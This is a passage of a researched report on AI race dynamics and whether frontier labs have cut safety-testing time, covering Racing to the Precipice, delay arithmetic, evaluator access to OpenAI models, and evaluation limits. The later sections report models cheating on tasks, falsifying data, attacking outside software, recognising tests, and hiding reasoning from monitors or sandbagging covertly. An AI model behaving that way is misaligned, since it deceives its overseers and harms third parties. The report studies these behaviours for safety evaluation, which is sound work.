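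New models also matter for the speed of development. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and in his account the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also warns that safety measures may slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Safety work competes with computing power and expensive researchers for limited funds. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety.

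Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show that Anthropic recognises the pressure but not how strong it is. They still deserve more weight than a leader's remark in an interview, because misleading investors carries legal penalties.

### Why the same belief can lengthen testing

Someone who expects a dangerous model soon should value a good test more. Suppose another week of testing costs a company $500 million and a disaster would do $200 billion of damage, the low end of the "hundreds of billions" Amodei fears from a hostile swarm. The week is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 400 chance of preventing the disaster. A leader who thinks a dangerous model is ten years away will put the chance far below that, while one who thinks it is six months away may put it higher.

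But a company would not pay for all of the damage itself. If it expects to pay for only a tenth, the week of testing must have at least a 1 in 40 chance of preventing the disaster to make financial sense. The benefit shrinks further if the leader believes a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. So two leaders can agree about the danger but test for very different lengths of time because they disagree about what their rivals will do.

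In-house use makes checks more burdensome, but also more valuable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model could pass on flaws to the models it helps to build, and that people might find these flaws hard to detect or remove. If a check catches a flaw before the model starts this work, developers have to fix it only in that model and not in its successors as well. Anthropic had argued in June that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if those systems could build their own successors.

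Amodei's behaviour in November fits this reasoning. Faster progress led him to conclude that the industry must slow down enough to steer. He also said that Anthropic was delaying its next model as a precaution, not because of an incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so the delay may also have been a response to them.

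### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016) models how much safety competing teams would choose if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

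A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, a team can overtake the others just by dropping some precautions.

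The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and everyone chooses the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would already have won one time in *n*, and the added risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

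When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can have without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Halving the lead therefore halves this maximum, unless the original lead was big enough for complete safety.

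In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
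| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk, and more teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. Making all capabilities public is usually worse than letting each team know only its own, but this can reverse when enmity and *μ* are both low.

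The model does not include time, so a belief that time is short can only affect testing through its other variables. A leader who thinks the next AI model will decide the whole race will mind losing more, which raises *e*. If companies are so close that skipping a few weeks of tests could decide who wins, *μ* is low, and as *μ* approaches zero, the teams take no precautions.

Several of the model's assumptions fit today's companies badly. The race ends when one team wins, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic overtake each other every few months and both keep selling. Only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch, and a company in third place could have a similar accident. Enmity is the same between all teams, while Amodei plainly minds an authoritarian state winning more than he minds OpenAI winning. The teams also choose their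 level of safety only once and cannot make agreements, although the paper suggests that agreements could move them away from the equilibrium.

Safety work can also save a team time. OpenAI lost two weeks of training to the break-in, and better precautions might have prevented that. Amodei thinks companies can compete on safety too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

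"Racing to the Precipice" judged in 2013 that real teams knew almost nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies now publish benchmark scores at every launch and can use each other's products, but they hide their unreleased models, so they fall somewhere between the second and third columns of the table, where the risk is higher. The numbers in the table are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure *μ* or *e* for a real company. The rule for public capabilities, that a leader gives up some of its lead to take precautions, applies best to today's companies.

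### How much of a lead does a delay use up?

Suppose a company is 13 weeks, or 91 days, ahead of its nearest rival. How much of that lead it loses by waiting depends on whether the rival keeps working or waits equally long.

| Delay | Lead left if the rival keeps working | Share of the lead used | Lead left if the rival waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 77 days | 15% | 91 days |
| Six weeks | 49 days | 46% | 91 days |
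| 60 days | 31 days | 66% | 91 days |
| 90 days | 1 day | 99% | 91 days |

The table uses real delays. Six weeks is the minimum delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build better ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every American developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a company with a 13-week lead observed the 90-day wait alone, it would be level with its rival after one model. Even a 14-day wait for each new model would use up the lead by the seventh.

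The last column shows why a company might refuse to wait alone but support the same wait for everyone. In June Anthropic backed a pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions", as Fortune reported. A law that bound only American companies would keep them in the same order relative to each other, but it would shrink their lead over China. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of it.

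These percentages are upper limits for the waiting periods, because a company barred from using its newest model for capabilities research can still use an older one. The delay to pretraining may also set the company back by less than six weeks if staff use the time to prepare a better run.

80,000 Hours argues that a pause will set a company back much further once AI does all the research. If one company pauses for a month while thousands of copies of a rival's AI work around the clock, the rival could make several months' worth of progress. This would widen the gap in capability, but the paused company would lose only a month if it could improve just as quickly when it resumed. A leader who cares mainly about having the stronger system will still find the larger gap alarming, and one who expects full self-improvement soon has more reason to fear even a short pause.

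### Separating leaders' words from the competition behind them

Companies would compete even if their leaders said nothing publicly. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They argue that race talk can make cooperation harder and encourage people to cut corners on safety, even if the race is partly imaginary. They did not measure these effects, and they were writing about countries as well as companies. In the race model, such talk can raise enmity, and a leader who boasts about his company's progress also gives rivals information about its capability.

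Warnings can have the opposite effect on rivals. Hours after Amodei announced his delay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They may have been responding to him, or they could equally have planned the essay for that day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

Leaders and staff influence each other. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Altman told an interviewer on the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. What leaders tell governments matters most if it leads to a law that binds every company, because then no company loses a lead by testing longer.

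Investors' reaction to the delay is especially hard to interpret, because *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three other possible causes of the share price jump that day. Reports said the company was about to make an announcement about encryption, traders were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes. Index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and financing events. But almost any warning that autumn would have fallen within three weeks of such an event, because the company released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November.

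September offers a better test, because Amodei was calling for a slowdown while competition gave Anthropic a reason to move quickly. He made the call, addressed to the whole industry, in an essay on 12 September. A week later, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. This suggests that competition influenced the launch date more than the essay did. But Anthropic may have finished most of its tests before the essay appeared, and Amodei's call to the industry was not a promise that his own company would slow down.

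Dated test plans would help show whether competition or a leader's belief about timelines changes the time given to testing. If a company shortened its plan after a rival's launch, when its own leader had said nothing new, competition would be the likelier cause. If it lengthened the plan after its leader became more worried, while rivals kept releasing models, the belief would probably have mattered. Researchers could also compare companies, such as Amodei's and Zuckerberg's, that face the same rivals but whose leaders disagree about timelines. During the two weeks in August when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models, other companies had a little less to fear from waiting. If fear of losing a lead shortens testing, some of them should have used those weeks to test for longer.

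## Has the time for safety testing in fact been cut?

OpenAI spent much less time testing its models in 2024 and early 2025 than it had spent testing GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Since then, the known testing times have both risen and fallen. The best-documented cases are all from OpenAI. Most of the figures measure how long external evaluators had access to a model, because companies rarely publish how many hours their own staff spend on tests.

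### From six months to one week

GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to the Financial Times report covered in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing, according to Windows Central's account of the same report.

The six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its release are a generous baseline for testing time. OpenAI said at launch that it had used them to make the model safer and better aligned, so they probably included fixing problems as well as testing for them. The period must also have begun around September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI had few paying customers waiting for its next model and no rival had a popular chatbot.

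The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week before launching it that May. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet it. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

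A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests confirmed that they took a week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had spent the previous few weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The whole effort therefore took longer than the week spent running the tests.

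The representative had also anticipated the problem. In April he agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling the launch, but it did less to help the people who had to interpret the results. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse them.

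An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. The company and its critics therefore agree on how long the tests lasted and don't want to repeat the experience, but they disagree about whether the tests were good enough.

### Did OpenAI allow more time in 2025?

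Testing time doesn't seem to have been cut at first. In February 2025, OpenAI gave METR an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before releasing the model. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts a Financial Times report from that April, which said that staff and outside groups had just days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with months in the past. People involved complained that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

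Some of the complaints were about which tests OpenAI ran. It had committed to fine-tuning models for some tests, which means training a copy further on specialised material to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. This needs purpose-made data and outside experts, so skipping it can save far more time than running the other tests faster. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "the public deserves to know" if the company was not keeping this commitment.

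Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training is finished. One called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints can give testers more time, since they can start before training ends. It becomes a problem if later training changes the model in a way that matters and nobody repeats the tests.

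Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a "good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said it had saved time by automating tests. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning, which concerned work that OpenAI had reportedly not done at all on its newer models.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the Financial Times published its story. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's evaluation of earlier checkpoints "spanned 15 days". This is longer than "just days" suggests, though the newspaper was describing several groups of testers, and others may have had less time. The card's section on outside assessments also covers Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Pattern Labs, a security firm, but doesn't state how long their work took.

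METR considered 15 days a short time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it conducted its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR also considered testing before release insufficient on its own, so extra days would have addressed only part of its objection.

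METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR's time with OpenAI's models had grown from one week to about two and then to four within six months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because two are counted back from the release date and one is the length of the work. But they contradict the idea that OpenAI gave its evaluators less time with every model.

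By November, METR had also found a way to spend less time on each launch. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest step up from GPT-5, so METR checked whether it fitted the existing trend and extended that trend by six months using aggressive assumptions. The projected models still fell short of the abilities METR was worried about. If an evaluator can conclude that six months of gradual progress would not produce those abilities, it needs only enough time with the next model to confirm that the model still fits the trend. The method depends partly on assurances from OpenAI, such as that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and METR did not verify these independently.

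Not all the work was finished in time. METR could not complete a fully fair comparison of different scaffolds during its assessment, though it attributed this to infrastructure problems rather than a deadline. The commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* asked why OpenAI had not waited a few more days for Irregular to test the model with compaction. This feature, which OpenAI was about to sell, condenses earlier work so that a model can continue with a very long task.

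### What evaluators had in 2026

In June 2026, METR had deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol than it would have had by testing only the finished product. METR (2026) lists the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's full written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR doesn't say how long it had this access or complain about the length.

The lack of a complaint is weak evidence that the time was sufficient. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review led to no changes that METR considered problematic. Still, an evaluator needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model, so it has some reason not to publicize minor complaints. For the same reason, a public complaint deserves attention.

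The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes two such complaints. One is UK AISI's complaint about limited testing time and unfinished tests, mentioned earlier in connection with monitorability. The other came from Apollo Research, which had Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but told OpenAI that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given the "limited evaluation window" and how often Astra seemed to detect that it was being tested.

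80,000 Hours put this more strongly, writing that the testers had told OpenAI "they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". Apollo's statement covered only its own tests for deception and sabotage. Other evaluators had reached clearer findings about Astra's skill in biology and hacking.

Apollo had only three days to test Astra, even though OpenAI was not rushing the model out and had already slowed its development. An outside evaluator can therefore get only a few days even when a launch is delayed by weeks. One likely reason is that Apollo tested a near-final version, which existed only towards the end of development. To give Apollo two weeks with that version, OpenAI would probably have had to postpone the launch again or finish the model earlier.

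UK AISI was also still testing Astra when the card came out. It had built a new test of whether the model would attack third-party software projects during a hacking exercise, and was running follow-up experiments to find out whether Astra behaved differently when it thought the exercise was simulated. OpenAI released the model before those experiments were finished.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested it, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This was a wide range of outside testers, but that is little evidence of how long each of them had.

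In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. The company recognised that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it. The disclosure does not establish that Anthropic had shortened its tests, and staff might have used the model for this work even without time pressure, since Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code.

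The dates of METR's reports give a little information about other recent models. METR published its report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, so it must have had access beforehand. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no separate evaluation report for Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, or for any model from Google, Meta or xAI. METR may still have tested them, because some of its work appears only in companies' system cards. But readers can't tell from METR's reports whether Google, Meta or xAI have cut testing time.

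### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, nearly three months after launching the model. METR's report on the model is dated 7 August. Customers had therefore been using GPT-4o for months before outsiders could read a full account of the tests that OpenAI had done in one week in May.

Other companies had similar delays in 2025. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description of the model's abilities, but it meant that OpenAI decided for itself when it owed the public a report.

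A card's lateness is a poor measure of testing time, because a company can test a model thoroughly and then take weeks to write up the results, or rush the tests and publish on time. But a late card does prevent outside criticism when it could most easily affect a launch. An early card can still lack detail. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* criticised Google's Gemini 3 card for obscuring many key results and found little sign of a robust set of tests behind it.

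OpenAI has since published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day, but it keeps editing its cards. Besides its September changes to the Astra card, it added a section to the o3 card eight days after release and changed the wording about self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. Frequent corrections, though welcome, suggest that at least the writing was rushed. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* proposes that once a company has decided a model is safe to release, it could publish the results it has, call them incomplete, and promise the rest soon. Readers would then know which tests were still running.

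### What the number of days leaves out

An evaluator can do far more in a day than in 2023. In one of its tests, Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times under ordinary conditions and another 20,000 times as a control, within the three days it had. OpenAI's staff ran both Astra and its predecessor on 54,218 tasks from the company's internal coding work. One person reading both models' responses, at five minutes each, would need about four and a half working years. An automated monitor flagged 107 of the responses as serious, which a small team could read in a day or two.

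Automation saves less time on work that depends on human judgement. Someone still has to design each test, read the puzzling results and decide what they mean, and Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for only two days. Comparing testing periods in days therefore exaggerates the loss of testing that machines can repeat, but is fairer for tests that need human judgement.

Testing also starts well before the weeks around a release. OpenAI says outside labs have evaluated early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. For Astra, the company also monitored training runs and tested the model before internal use. Apollo's three days don't include any of this work. If a company moves tests from the end of training to the middle, the final testing period can shrink while the total amount of testing grows.

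METR now does part of its work separately from model launches. In 2026 it carried out two broader risk assessments, one from February to March and the other, the study of Anthropic's pace of research, from August to October. METR also wants to examine whether agents inside a company could get away with serious harm, and whether training may hide evidence of worse misbehaviour. In its report on Sol, it wrote that outsiders cannot check some of this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because it requires deep access to internal systems. An evaluator with this priority might reasonably accept a short testing period before launch in exchange for months inside the company.

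The figures also omit models that fail their tests. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its instructions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Counting only released models leaves out the cases in which testing had the largest effect, and so makes companies look hastier than they are.

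### Is there a trend, and do stated timelines explain it?

The table brings together the OpenAI models for which someone has given a length of testing or access.

| Model | Release | Known testing time | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months in all, probably including repairs | At release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for OpenAI's own tests of catastrophic risk; "squeezed" | August 2024 |
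| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR had an earlier version one week before release | At release |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR worked for 15 days, "a relatively short time" | At release |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR had access four weeks before release | At release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo had three days, a "limited evaluation window"; UK AISI also reported limited time | At release |

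Testing time did fall after GPT-4. The Financial Times's sources described a change from months to days, and OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4o's testing took a single week. Even if half of GPT-4's six months went to repairs, the remaining three months of testing would be about twelve times as long as GPT-4o's week.

There is no clear trend after 2024. A proper comparison would need the same evaluator doing similar work on several models in a row. METR's figures for 2025 come closest, and its access grew during that year. Apollo's three days in 2026 are not comparable with those figures, because Apollo runs different tests and may always have had less time than METR.

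More frequent releases also explain part of the fall in testing time since GPT-4. Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within about three months. If OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra for six months after finishing it, a stronger model would have been ready before the tests ended. A small improvement over the previous model can justify shorter tests, as METR argued for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That argument is much weaker for Astra, which was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

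People close to the tests have mostly blamed launch dates and competition. The staff who complained about GPT-4o blamed a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left the company that February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Financial Times's sources named particular rivals. None of them is reported to have said that OpenAI cut testing because its leaders expected far more powerful AI within a year or two.

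The dates do not support that explanation either. If belief in short timelines were the main cause, testing should be clearly shorter in 2026 than in 2024. Apollo's three days fit that prediction, but the weeks OpenAI added before Astra's release do not. GPT-4o's single week of testing came in 2024, well before the leaders' warnings of 2026, and METR's longest known access to an OpenAI model before release came after its shortest.

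OpenAI's leaders spoke with some urgency on the day they released Astra. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", meaning that AI was matching people at most tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. He also said that safety had to become the company's top priority, and Pachocki said it must be willing to slow down when it lacked confidence in a model's safety. OpenAI had just slowed down for that reason, but it had also given Apollo only three days for testing.

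A belief about timelines could still affect safety testing indirectly, if it leads the company's leaders to set earlier launch dates. To testers, this would look like an ordinary deadline, and staff who weren't involved in setting the date couldn't tell whether the belief had influenced it.

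## Would more time make the tests more informative?

Apollo said its results were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment because the testing period was short and Astra often seemed to know it was being tested. More time would have solved the first problem but perhaps not the second. Testers can fix some other weaknesses of today's tests with more time, staff and computing, but the rest require better methods that nobody has invented yet.

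### What testers could do with extra weeks

The simplest use of extra time is to finish tests already under way. UK AISI had put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. These actions included supply-chain attacks, which plant bad code in software that other people rely on. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that Astra had completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. This result would have been useful before the launch, because OpenAI's own tests had found Astra much better than Sol at staying within its instructions.

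Extra time also helps testers find a model's full ability. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser for the first time, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Longer runs with better tools could show whether Astra is able to solve them.

Testers also need time to repair the tests themselves. In one test that involved finding flaws in browser software, OpenAI discovered that the public grading program could not reliably identify what had caused a flaw. The company had to add a second AI agent to check the cause.

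Audits of training take the longest. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days in total at OpenAI to study what the agents did.

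### Three results for one model

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on many of the tasks, so the result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
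| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The upper end of the middle one is more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks.

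More time would partly help, because testers could close the shortcuts, rerun the tasks and add longer ones. But a new model may find new shortcuts. According to The Decoder, UK AISI found that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model, with no clear link to how capable the model is. Testers therefore can't predict from a model's capability how much of their data it will spoil by cheating.

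Longer tasks also need human completion times for comparison. Suppose METR wanted 20 tasks of four working weeks each, with three people attempting every one. That would take 9,600 hours of skilled work, or more than four and a half years for one person. Hiring sixty people to work at the same time could cut this to four weeks, if the tasks were ready and all sixty experts were free at once, but no amount of money could cut it further because each task takes that long.

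### Tests go out of date while people build them

If this length keeps doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimates, models will be able to do tasks four times as long by the time a set of tests that takes eight months to build is ready. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The table gives this factor for three speeds of progress. The last row covers eight months of building the tests and a year of using them.

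| Months since design began | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 32 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

If models can do 16-hour tasks when testers start designing a test, the test needs 64-hour tasks when it is first used and 512-hour tasks, about 13 working weeks, a year later. Testers can write harder tasks from the start, but then every current model may score zero, and the testers can't tell whether a task is hard or broken. OpenAI retired one set of research questions partly because some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions.

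The Astra system card describes many tests that had become too easy. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to decide whether a model reached the High level for hacking, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the same level. Astra scored 99.99% on a test of whether a model sticks to its developer's rules when a user tries to override them, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in its successor.

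Holding back one finished model for a month does little about this if the company spends the month training a stronger one. Pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities, helps test builders more. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the same eight-month project would be ready after one doubling instead of two.

### How often did Astra recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Forkast, a trade news site, reports 16% for Sol, but Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning when it made the Astra comparison. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence of a steep rise from Sol to Astra.

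The rate was lower in a more realistic test by OpenAI. To compare Astra and Sol, the company took conversations from past coding jobs, cut each one off at a certain point, and had the model write the next turn while another AI model simulated the software tools' replies. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

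One of Apollo's results shows why this matters. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Astra behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises half of them, its falsification rate in the tests it doesn't recognise would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's. But if it recognises 99% of tests, usually without writing this down, that rate would be 17%. Apollo could count only the awareness that Astra put into words, so it could not determine which case was true even with a million more runs.

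OpenAI tried to correct for this by dropping every coding job in which either model had written that it might be in a test. In the remaining jobs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. This evidence is useful but has the same limitation, because those jobs could include tests that Astra recognised without saying so.

Awareness can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it rightly concludes that they aren't real, the exercises are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. However, UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before doing something out of bounds.

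Testers are therefore trying to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, checking whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell testing from real use. UK AISI has also built a tool that imitates the software around a model in ordinary use. OpenAI takes a similar approach by using real past jobs. These methods take time to develop, and nobody knows how long they will keep working as models get better at spotting a simulation.

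### What happened to Astra's written reasoning

Astra's monitorability dropped mainly because its written reasoning changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating and better at controlling what it writes.

Part of the change is that Astra needs to write out less of its reasoning. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model can solve without any written reasoning, based on how long the problem would take a human. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

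OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning by giving them odd rules for it, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked who the "masked man on the white horse" was and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

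In another test, closer to the real danger, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Some attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every one.

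Watching a model's actions works less well against sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, the monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. A company that relies on low scores to show that a model is not dangerous should worry about this, although OpenAI did not report finding Astra sandbagging without being told to.

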